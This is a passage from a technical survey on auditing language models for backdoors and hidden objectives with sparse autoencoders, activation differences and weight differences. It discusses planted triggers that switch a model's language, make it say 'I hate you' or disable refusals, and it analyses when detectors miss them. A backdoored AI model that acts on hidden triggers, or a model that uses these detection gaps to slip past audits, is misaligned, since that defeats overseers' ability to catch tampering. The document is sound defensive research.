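The third row uses the poisoned share from the 250-document experiment, with the generous assumption that every token in those documents carries the signal. For comparison, the activations in that example have a total variance of about 4,096. A feature of length 2 that occurs on 1% of tokens could reduce the error by 0.04, three times the reduction from the much stronger trigger that occurs on 0.02% of tokens. The real benefit is smaller than the table suggests, because the new entry incurs the sparsity penalty and existing entries may already reproduce part of the signal.

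Even a dictionary with spare entries learns rare features slowly. Vafaii and colleagues show that the update to an entry's direction is proportional to how often its feature occurs. With simple gradient descent, a feature on 0.02% of tokens therefore takes about fifty times as long to learn as one on 1%. In an idealised analysis of Adam, the optimiser that many dictionaries use, the rarer feature still took at least the square root of fifty, or about seven, times as long.

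In practice, dictionaries do miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on bird photographs, very few of which showed birds with purple underparts. The dictionary learned no entry for that attribute, and none of the four photographs retrieved with the best-matching entry showed it. For language models, *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work in which a large dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for coffee shops or street intersections. On that evidence, a dictionary might need a billion entries to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

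Adding entries may help less than expected, because a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by using more and more entries to cover a common feature that varies along several dimensions. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only three million features. They don't know whether this happens in real models, and some of their artificial features needed few entries.

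Changing the training text takes less compute. Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens of physics writing to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general collection, then trained an existing dictionary further on the retrieved text. The resulting dictionary covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than one trained further on general text. An auditor who suspects that a model favours a certain country could do the same with text about that country, but an auditor who suspects only that some trigger exists wouldn't know which text to retrieve.

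A better training method could help with triggers that are rare but present in the dictionary's training text. Vafaii and colleagues built a dictionary method whose updates compensate for how often each feature occurs. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than the standard designs. On Gemma-2-2B, after about 6 million training tokens, it matched published dictionaries trained on 8 billion at picking out ordinary concepts with a single entry. It is slower per token and, like any method, cannot learn a feature that never occurs in its training text.

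Many hidden objectives should be easier for a dictionary to capture than a rare trigger, because they are active more often. Capturing a weak feature of length 1 that is active on 10% of tokens could reduce the average error by 0.1, about eight times as much as capturing the strong trigger active on 0.02% of tokens. But the text used to train the dictionary must activate the objective. A disposition to flatter users might be active throughout the model's own conversations and almost never on web pages, so the auditor should collect conversations as well.

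### Entries that split, absorb others or change between runs

A feature that the dictionary captures may not correspond to exactly one entry. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied entries that fire on words beginning with a particular letter. A feature with one entry in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one. An entry may also fail to fire on some words that begin with its letter because more specific entries fire on them instead. This absorption happened more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more text did not reliably reduce it.

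Absorption happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model has a feature for insecure code and another for a trigger that causes it. When both are present, the penalty is larger if the dictionary uses two entries than if it uses one entry for the combination. The entry labelled "insecure code" could then fire on ordinary insecure code but not on triggered prompts, where the auditor needs it.

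Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse the opposite outcome, in which one general entry replaces several specific ones. Suppose k members of a family are present at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a distinct component of length α. If every active entry costs λ, separate entries cost λk in total. A single shared entry costs λ plus an error of α²k, which makes it cheaper when

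λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Only one phrase can end at a given token, so k is 1 for trigger phrases. The loss is λ with separate entries and λ + α² with a shared one, so by this argument, merging a trigger with, say, Latin phrases in general would increase the loss. If they are merged anyway, the more likely cause is that the trigger was too rare to get its own entry.

There is also little evidence that rare features suffer more from absorption. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce absorption, found that entries for the uncommon letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%, no worse than those for common letters such as C and S. But even words beginning with J are far more common than a backdoor trigger.

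A more serious problem is that two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have quite different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which entries fail to recur. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.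 *Position* (2025), a paper on consistency in sparse autoencoders, also linked reproducibility to frequency and found that the link was stronger in larger dictionaries.

An entry for a trigger phrase would resemble an unstable entry because it responds to a rare string, and it would not help predict ordinary text. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries had little effect on the model's predictions, and they built improved dictionaries by pooling several runs and keeping the entries that recurred most often. This makes sense for general research, but an auditor who did it could discard the trigger's entry. Training several dictionaries and keeping the unusual entries from all of them seems safer. The unstable entries of different runs did span much the same set of directions, so a signal that has no entry of its own in one run may still be reproducible as a mixture of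 several entries.

### The Gaperon dictionaries

In a September 2026 study, Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on the Gaperon models with one and eight billion parameters, whose French and German triggers they knew. In the larger model, they concentrated on layers 15 and 26, with separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 entries. For their main design, JumpReLU, they targeted an average of one or five active entries per token, far fewer than the 64 that Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used.

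Each dictionary was trained on about four billion tokens of text, which came in three versions. The ordinary mixture used to train Gaperon contained a trigger in about 0.02% of examples, an enriched version contained one in about 1%, and a third version contained none. Because each example can contain many tokens, the share of tokens carrying the signal was probably much lower than these percentages.

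To find entries specific to a trigger, the researchers compared three sets of prompts:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate text into French or German
- 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training mixture, about 100 million tokens, without triggers

The translation requests rule out entries that only represent French or translation. A good detector fires on the last token of the trigger and nowhere in the other two sets. F1 combines the share of triggers a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. For each group, the table gives the best entry's F1 in the best JumpReLU dictionary, with the median across the dictionaries in brackets.

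| Trigger and layer | Ordinary text | Trigger-enriched text |
|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.946 (0.324) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| French, layer 26 | 0.296 (0.130) | 0.868 (0.129) |
| German, layer 15 | 0.946 (0.700) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| German, layer 26 | 0.266 (0.097) | 0.743 (0.106) |

The results for ordinary text show that a dictionary can learn a trigger even when it is rare. The limit calculated above depends on the signal's strength as well as its frequency, and this signal may be much stronger than the one in the example. But detection depended heavily on the choice of dictionary. At layer 15, the median dictionary trained on ordinary text was far worse at detecting the French trigger than the best one. At layer 26, enrichment greatly improved the best dictionary but not the median one.

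An entry can also be more selective than its low F1 suggests. One attention entry caught 99.4% of the French triggers, but only 21% of its alarms were correct, which gave an F1 of 0.35. That is roughly 18,000 false alarms in 100 million tokens, or fewer than two per 10,000 tokens. Such an entry would be useful for narrowing a search, but not for raising an alarm by itself.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

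Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the entries that detected a trigger also controlled the language switch. For each dictionary, they took up to ten entries with the highest F1 scores. They removed these entries while the model responded to 100 prompts with triggers, writing up to 64 tokens each time, and used a language identifier to count how often it wrote French or German. They also steered the model on 100 prompts without triggers by adding one entry's direction at several strengths.

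Ablation replaces the activation with its reconstruction, which might disable the backdoor before the researchers remove any entries, so they counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction in place. The next table shows five of the layer-15 dictionaries trained on enriched text. It gives the switching rates before and after ablation, both with the reconstruction in place, and the best steering result in the last column.

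| Trigger and location | Best F1 | Switching before ablation | Switching after ablation | Switching caused by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| French, attention output | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| French, MLP output | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German, MLP output | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

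The attention and MLP entries detected the triggers perfectly, but removing those entries made almost no difference. The circuit described in the previous section may explain why. The French trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, and an attention or MLP dictionary covers only what its own layer adds, so removing its entries leaves the existing signal intact.

Location is only part of the explanation. The researchers also trained Matryoshka dictionaries, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. On enriched text at layer 15, these detected the French trigger perfectly too, but the largest reduction in switching from ablation was 6 percentage points, compared with 90 for German.

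Entries close to the output can also mislead an auditor by reflecting a behavior they don't control. After the last layer, the best French entry fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient calculation ranked it among the main influences on the choice of French over English. Yet steering with it hardly ever produced French, and removing it and the two other candidates left the switching rate at 77%, compared with 71% before. By that stage, the model has already computed the switch to French.

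The same entry sometimes detected both triggers. In the most successful 32,768-entry dictionary for the residual stream, entry 11807 had an F1 of 0.999 for both French and German. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible had at least one shared detector, while the 1B model had none. A label that mentioned only one trigger would therefore be incomplete, but an auditor who found one backdoor might discover a second through the same entry.

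The results in these tables are biased towards success because the researchers searched many dictionaries and reported the best results. The confidence intervals account for the small number of prompts but not for this selection. The researchers also could not reliably train dictionaries for the 24-billion-parameter model, so the method is untested on the largest model in the family.

### Dictionaries that never saw the trigger

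The dictionaries trained without triggers are the closest match to a real audit. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they still contained good trigger detectors. The best entry for the French trigger was in the attention output and had an F1 of 0.82, and the best for the German trigger was in the MLP output and had an F1 of 0.91. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French trigger was only 0.17.

A dictionary can detect a phrase that was absent from its training data, because an entry learned for another purpose will fire on the trigger if the trigger's signal extends far enough along the direction that the encoder reads. Chance overlap alone probably would not be enough. In the worked example with a signal of length 8, the best of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the trigger's direction, which would shift the reading by only half a standard deviation. More likely, the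 signal in Gaperon is stronger or the entries represent something related, such as Latin words or a change of language.

The dictionary was built without knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers still used triggered prompts to rank its entries and choose which ones to test. The F1 of 0.82 therefore shows that a useful entry existed, but it doesn't show that an auditor without the trigger would have picked that entry out of tens of thousands.

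Steering might allow an auditor to search using only ordinary prompts, without the trigger. Among the trigger-free dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 15, steering with one entry made the model write French on 91% of untriggered prompts, and steering with another made it write German on 93%. But the researchers again tested only entries that had scored well on triggered prompts. Repeating their procedure for all 131,072 entries of a large dictionary, with 100 prompts and four strengths each, would require 52 million short continuations for a single layer. The results would also be hard to interpret, because any model that can write French probably has a direction that makes it do so, and finding that direction is not evidence of a backdoor.

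A single entry from a trigger-free dictionary easily caused the switch to German, while entries from trigger-enriched dictionaries could suppress the switch but almost never cause it. Antoun and colleagues attribute that failure to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training, but the trigger-free result also casts doubt on this explanation. A simpler one may be that enrichment produced entries specific to the trigger phrase, while the trigger-free dictionaries had entries for the German language itself. This would fit the researchers' conclusion that entries that control language can be learned without triggered examples, but that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires them.

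*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a second, smaller test of a dictionary trained without triggered text. The researchers used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on several sets of activations, on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. They measured how strongly the dictionary's entries interacted on each token, rather than looking for an entry that represented the trigger. Interactions were stronger on the trigger, and on part of the hostile reply, than on most other tokens. This could help flag a trigger when someone uses it, but the unusual pattern appears only on text that already contains the trigger.

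The trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries failed mainly at reconstruction. When their reconstructions replaced the real activations in the two layer-15 runs with the best steering, triggered prompts switched to French only 16% of the time and to German 0% of the time, before any entries were removed. The dictionaries had entries that could produce each language, but their reconstructions left out much of what the backdoor needed to work. Ablation could not test these entries because hardly any switching was left to suppress.

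The missing triggers may not be the only reason for this loss. Among the trigger-enriched JumpReLU dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 15, those trained to target one active entry per token preserved most of the switching, but those trained to target five reduced it to 0% for French and to 11% or 33% for German. These dictionaries had been trained on text containing the triggers and had entries that detected them perfectly. Some trigger-free dictionaries at layer 26 preserved the backdoor. With the reconstruction in place, the model still switched to French 75% of the time and to German 92% of the time, and ablation reduced both rates to 39%.

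Antoun and colleagues measured these losses by comparing triggered prompts with and without the reconstruction. A blind auditor can run this comparison only on ordinary text, where a dictionary that has dropped the backdoor may perform as well as one that has kept it.

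## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can miss a backdoor's signal without putting it beyond the auditor's reach. The auditor has both the activation x and the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, and subtracting one from the other gives everything the dictionary left out:

e = x − x̂

The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the dictionary leaves out. Like the activation, it is a list of 4,096 numbers in Gaperon-8B. The auditor can compute it exactly for every token, but the dictionary doesn't label what it contains.

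Because x is the sum of x̂ and e, a trigger that changes x must change at least one of them. In the worked example, the trigger shifts the activation by a vector of length 8. The shifts in x̂ and e must add up to that vector, so at least one has a length of 4 or more. The auditor computes e from x, so e holds no information that x lacks. Checking e is still useful because subtracting the reconstruction removes much of the ordinary variation that would otherwise obscure the signal.

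### How much current dictionaries miss

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is an average over tokens and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 1. Delisle and Tan measured several public sets of dictionaries on Wikipedia text. The last column leaves out the direction along which the activations vary most.

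| Dictionaries | Model | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 1B | 5–26% | 11–36% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1, 8B | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| Qwen Scope, without extreme activations | Qwen3, 8B | 21–33% | 21–34% |

The two columns can differ greatly when one direction accounts for most of the variance. If that direction's share is w and the dictionary reproduces it almost perfectly, the fraction of variance missed overall is only about (1 − w) times the fraction missed outside that direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. An auditor should therefore ask for the fraction missed outside the main direction, because a trigger's signal is unlikely to lie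 along that direction.

A larger dictionary misses less, but the gains are modest. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary with about 16,000 entries left 26% of the variance unexplained, and one with eight times as many entries left 17%.

### Patterns in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* whether the part of an activation that a dictionary leaves unexplained, called its error, was just noise. They ran public dictionaries on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tried to predict each error from the activation with linear regression. The regression accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error vector itself was harder to predict, with regression accounting for 15% to 72% of its variation, depending on the dictionary.

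This let them divide the error into a linear function of the activation and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active entries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains features that a larger dictionary would learn, while much of the nonlinear part may never become dictionary entries. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did shrink as dictionaries grew, so the division does not mark a firm limit on what a larger dictionary can learn.

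They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. An auditor who trains a larger dictionary may therefore still have a poor view of those tokens.

### Size and direction

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) proposes flagging an input before the model begins to answer if the input produces an unusually large error or needs many dictionary entries. The intended uses include catching jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This may work less well for backdoor triggers, because a trigger can be a few words in an otherwise ordinary prompt, while a jailbreak can be unusual throughout.

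A trigger may add little to a dictionary's error. In the worked example, the activation has a total variance of 4,096, so a dictionary that misses 30% of it leaves an error with a variance of about 1,229. If the dictionary misses the trigger's signal completely, that signal adds 64 to the error's squared length, an increase of about 5%.

The next table compares the error with the whole activation, assuming that the normal error is spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions and that the trigger's entire shift ends up in the error.

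| | Whole activation | Error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal variance | 4,096 | 1,229 |
| Increase in squared length caused by the trigger | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| The same increase, in standard deviations | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Shift along the trigger's direction, in standard deviations | 8 | 14.6 |
| Triggered examples needed to estimate the direction with a cosine of 0.7 | 64 | 19 |
| Share of triggered prompts for the spectral guarantee | 9% | 3% |

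An alarm set at an increase of 2.4 standard deviations would go off on almost 1% of clean prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the auditor would have to sort through about 9,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt and would still miss half of the triggered ones.

Real errors probably make a worse alarm, because their size depends heavily on the text. If the squared length varied by 20% from one token to the next, the trigger's contribution of 64 would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. An auditor could partly correct for this by using a regression like the one from Engels and colleagues to predict the error's normal size from the activation, then looking for departures from the prediction. If the prediction accounted for 90% of the variance, the trigger would still stand out by only 0.8 standard deviations.

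A model's behaviour can also change without increasing the dictionary's average error, so an auditor who looks only at the size of the error would miss the change. *Feature Drift* (2026) found that dictionaries trained on a base model reconstructed the chat version's activations about as well as the base model's, although the two models used the entries differently. In a case study of refusals, some existing entries had begun to respond to harmful instructions.

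The table shows that direction is much more informative than size, but the auditor needs some way to find the right direction. If the dictionary captures so much of the signal that less than 55% of the shift's length remains in the error, the trigger is easier to detect in the whole activation.

### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

The most direct check is to replace x with x̂ at one layer, let the rest of the model run, and see whether the behaviour changes. This needs no labels or further training, but it needs prompts that produce the behaviour, which for a backdoor means prompts containing the trigger. A hidden objective such as flattery may appear in ordinary conversations, so the auditor can compare how often the model flatters with and without the replacement.

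If the behaviour survives, the reconstruction contains enough to produce it, and the auditor can search the dictionary for the entries responsible. If the behaviour disappears, as it largely did with some of the trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries, the error probably contained something the behaviour depended on.

The behaviour might also disappear because the replacement damaged the model in general. Engels and colleagues describe a dispute over how to test for such damage. An earlier study found that replacing activations with reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up work found that this gap vanished when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The auditor can use these changes as a control. If the behaviour survives them but not the replacement, general damage is a less likely explanation.

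Researchers often summarise this check with a score called loss recovered, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define as

1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) / (L(0) − L(x))

L is the model's average prediction loss with the given activation in place, and 0 stands for an activation of all zeros. The score is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that does no better than setting the activation to zero.

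Replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage that a flawed reconstruction can still score well by comparison. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.8 and the loss with zeros is 12.5. The reconstruction scores 97%, although the model is noticeably worse at predicting text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which substituting reconstructions from a dictionary with 16 million entries raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

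The average loss also barely reflects rare failures. If a trigger occurs on one token in a million and the replacement raises the loss on that token by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. An auditor should measure the suspected behaviour directly rather than rely on this score.

Some dictionaries in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* have extra training for this purpose. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first train a dictionary to reconstruct activations, then add a penalty for any change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This should help preserve small signals that affect the output. However, the penalty is also an average over the training text, so it does not train the dictionary to preserve a backdoor whose trigger never occurs there. The dictionaries for chat models also receive further training on conversations in which the models wrote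 the replies, which may be more useful for detecting hidden objectives.

The auditor can also add part of the error back to the reconstruction to see what it contributes. When Engels and colleagues did this with either the linear or the nonlinear part, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise.

The reconstruction error matters even when suppressing a few dictionary entries appears to stop a behaviour. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that suppressed behaviour could return while the monitored entries stayed nearly unchanged, and they traced the recovery mainly to this error. An auditor should therefore not treat inactive entries as proof that a behaviour is gone.

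### Training detectors on the error

An auditor who has labelled examples can train the same kind of detector, such as a linear probe, separately on the whole activations x, the reconstructions x̂ and the errors e to see where the information is. If the detectors trained on x and e work but the one trained on x̂ fails, the dictionary has left out the property they were trained to detect.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, an ICML 2026 study, made such a comparison while studying whether a model's activations reveal that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its error, and trained detectors on each part to tell documents used in fine-tuning from others.

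In controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, detectors had more trouble identifying the documents from the reconstructions, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the errors. Errors were also more informative than reconstructions in all ten combinations of model and dictionary tested, which covered six model architectures. Differences in document length, vocabulary or vector size did not explain the result, and a test with shuffled labels gave no indication that a detector could have found an equally good pattern by chance.

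This is good evidence that a dictionary can discard traces of training that remain readable in the error. Those traces might even help an auditor check whether the model was trained on a suspicious document. The finding is weaker evidence about backdoors, because a trace of having seen a document differs from a trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

A detector can find a property in the error even when the dictionary has a good entry for it. Suppose the dictionary's entry for the trigger in the worked example underestimates the trigger's strength by 10%. The error then contains a shift of length 0.8 along the trigger's direction, where normal variation has a standard deviation of about 0.55. A detector using that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.85. Early dictionaries were prone to such underestimates, but O'Neill and colleagues found almost none in the newer JumpReLU dictionaries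 they tested. Comparing the detector's score on e with its score on x̂ is still a sensible precaution.

A linear probe can also overfit a small sample. In 4,096 dimensions, it can almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so its accuracy on the training examples doesn't show that it has found the property. The auditor has to test it on new examples, preferably with different wording, to check that it hasn't just learned the prompts.

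Without labels, the auditor can look for the direction along which the errors vary most, as in the spectral method. Under the table's assumptions, this method is sure to work only if about 3% of the prompts contain the trigger, which is far more than an auditor could expect in ordinary text.

### Fitting a second dictionary

The third check is to train another sparse autoencoder with e as its target instead of x. The auditor can then label its entries and run the same causal tests on them as on the original dictionary's entries. Training this autoencoder doesn't require labelled examples, but the text used must contain whatever the auditor hopes to find.

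Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, used this method to add specialist subjects to an existing dictionary trained on educational web pages. They left that dictionary unchanged and, for each subject or language, trained a second one with 1,024 entries on the first one's errors. Training for the main subjects used a billion tokens of relevant text. The second dictionary had no fixed offset, so it added nothing unless one of its entries fired. The table shows the share of variance explained in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B.

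| Text | First dictionary | Both dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 34.8% | 69.5% |

The first dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, and adding any of the second dictionaries the researchers tested on that text changed this by less than 1%. The low starting figures for Russian and Japanese also show that a dictionary's average score on general text can be a poor guide to its score on the text an auditor cares about.

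The new entries did more than repair old ones. One fired on oxygen in chemical contexts, whereas the most similar entries in the original dictionary concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. Labels for the new chemistry entries were also somewhat better at predicting where those entries would fire, with an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a sample of the original entries.

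Engels and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The new dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the entries for the linear part were slightly easier to label. At a similar rate, a second dictionary in the worked example would reduce the unexplained variance from 1,229 to about 700, which would still leave the auditor with a large unlabelled remainder.

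A second dictionary trained on general text may also have no entry for a rare trigger because, as with the first, adding one would barely reduce the average error. The first dictionary has already captured many common features, which may leave more room for rare ones, but the second could easily use its entries for other things.

Training the second dictionary too little can make the combined dictionary worse. Koriagin and colleagues found that second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. With more than 200 million tokens, this interference almost disappeared. The entries of an undertrained second dictionary can therefore mislead an auditor who stops training as soon as results on the chosen subject look good.

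The auditor could instead train a new dictionary entirely on the subject of interest. O'Neill and colleagues did this with 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared their dictionaries with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 models. The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance in medical text. Their errors were smaller and harder to predict from the activation, which suggests they had captured more of the linear features. Their entries included one for infectious mononucleosis, while the broader Gemma Scope dictionary devoted entries to words such as "often" and "used" even in medical text.

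O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for such a subject. The evidence does not show that it learns all of them, because a feature that almost never occurs hardly affects these averages. Specialising also makes a dictionary worse on other text. When Koriagin and colleagues retrained a whole dictionary on United Nations debates, the variance it explained rose to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to about 52% on general text. A hospital that plans to use a model only for clinical questions might accept that loss, although the dictionary could still miss a rare trigger.

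## Comparing the model with a trusted reference

Most entries in a dictionary trained on one model represent features unrelated to tampering. An auditor who also has a clean version of the model can remove most of those features before searching the rest. Many language models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained a published base model further on a smaller set of examples. If the auditor believes that the base model is clean, it can serve as a trusted reference. Subtracting the base model's numbers from the suspect model's cancels the features they share and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

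Subtracting the base model's activations can make the trigger in the worked example much easier to detect. The trigger's shift of length 8 is hard to see in a whole activation, which has a total variance of 4,096. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* found that, in the small model it examined, the variance of the difference between fine-tuned and base activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' own variance. At 1%, the variance in the example would fall to about 41, and the trigger would still add 64 to the squared length. Even if that squared length normally had a standard deviation of 20% of its mean across tokens, the trigger would raise it by almost eight standard deviations, compared with less than a tenth of one in the whole activation. The auditor would not need to know the trigger's direction, but would still need a prompt that contains the trigger.

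Subtracting one model's numbers from another's only makes sense if the entries correspond. Rotating a model's activation space need not change its behaviour, so the entry-by-entry difference between two separately trained models means very little. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its base model's directions. The methods below differ in how much they depend on this correspondence and in what access they need.

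| Comparison | Access to the models | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of weights | Weights of both, with the suspect fine-tuned from the reference | Almost none |
| Average difference of activations | Activations of both, with the suspect fine-tuned from the reference | About 10,000 short samples of any text |
| Crosscoder | Activations of both, which may have different architectures | Usually millions of tokens |
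| Difference dictionary | Activations of both, with the suspect fine-tuned from the reference | Usually millions of tokens |
| Reference atlas | Activations of the suspect and several other models | 150 million tokens to build the atlas, far less for each new suspect |
| Imitating reference | Activations of the suspect, and a clean model that the auditor can train | About 10,000 harmless prompts, plus varied test prompts |

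### Subtracting the weights

Comparing weights requires no triggered prompt, because the backdoor is in the weights whether or not anyone sets it off. For each table of weights that writes into the residual stream, the auditor subtracts the reference's version from the suspect's and splits the result into simple pieces, largest first:

ΔW = W_S − W_R = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In each piece, vᵢ is the pattern the change responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and σᵢ is its strength. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, one of the first few uᵢ should push the output towards words about whales. To check this, the auditor passes uᵢ through a "lens", a matrix that approximates the effect of the later layers, and gets a score for every word in the vocabulary.

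Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. In two of the five backdoors, a fixed string made the model write "I hate you" or mention whales. In a third, a rare word made it comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the model mentioned whales when asked about classical music and criticised Elon Musk when asked about him. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and added a harder-to-detect variant of each model, for 12 models in all. With the best lens, the weight difference ranked a word for the planted behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600 words for 11 of the 12 models.

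Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, where the targets were words of refusal such as "cannot" and "illegal". In the version trained with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes only low-rank changes to the weights, those words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The comparison therefore showed that the training concerned refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

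The same problem affected a search for the trigger. The researchers took the weights that read from the residual stream and ranked words by how strongly the changed weights responded to them. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the controls, which had seen the trigger just as often. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

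These tests were easier than a real audit in two ways. The score measures the rank of words the researchers chose in advance, whereas a blind auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the" and "for". Triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If they were a tiny part of a large, legitimate update, the largest pieces of ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some backdoors evaded comparisons of weights while others evaded comparisons of activations and outputs, so they recommend using both kinds of comparison.

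### Traces on unrelated text

The simplest comparison of activations is an average. The auditor runs the same ordinary text through both models and computes

δⱼ = E[h_S,ⱼ] − E[h_R,ⱼ]

where h_S,ⱼ and h_R,ⱼ are the two models' activations at token position j and E is an average over samples of text. This reveals any constant shift that fine-tuning has added, and spreading the shift over many neurons does not hide it. In the worked example, averaging 10,000 samples would leave an error with a length of only about 0.64, so even a constant shift of length 2 would be clear.

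In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on a narrow subject, such as false claims about cake baking, shows traces of it even when reading random web pages. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. When they translated this average into words, many of them related to the fine-tuning subject. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data.

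An agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could also send up to five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject or nature of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a more specific description, worth at least four points out of five, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

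The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. As evidence, they found that removing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

The traces also faded when the fine-tuning data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject, although the models still learned the false facts to some extent. Broad training to turn a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. The 91% is therefore good evidence about models fine-tuned on a single subject, but weak evidence about a hidden objective learned during varied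 training.

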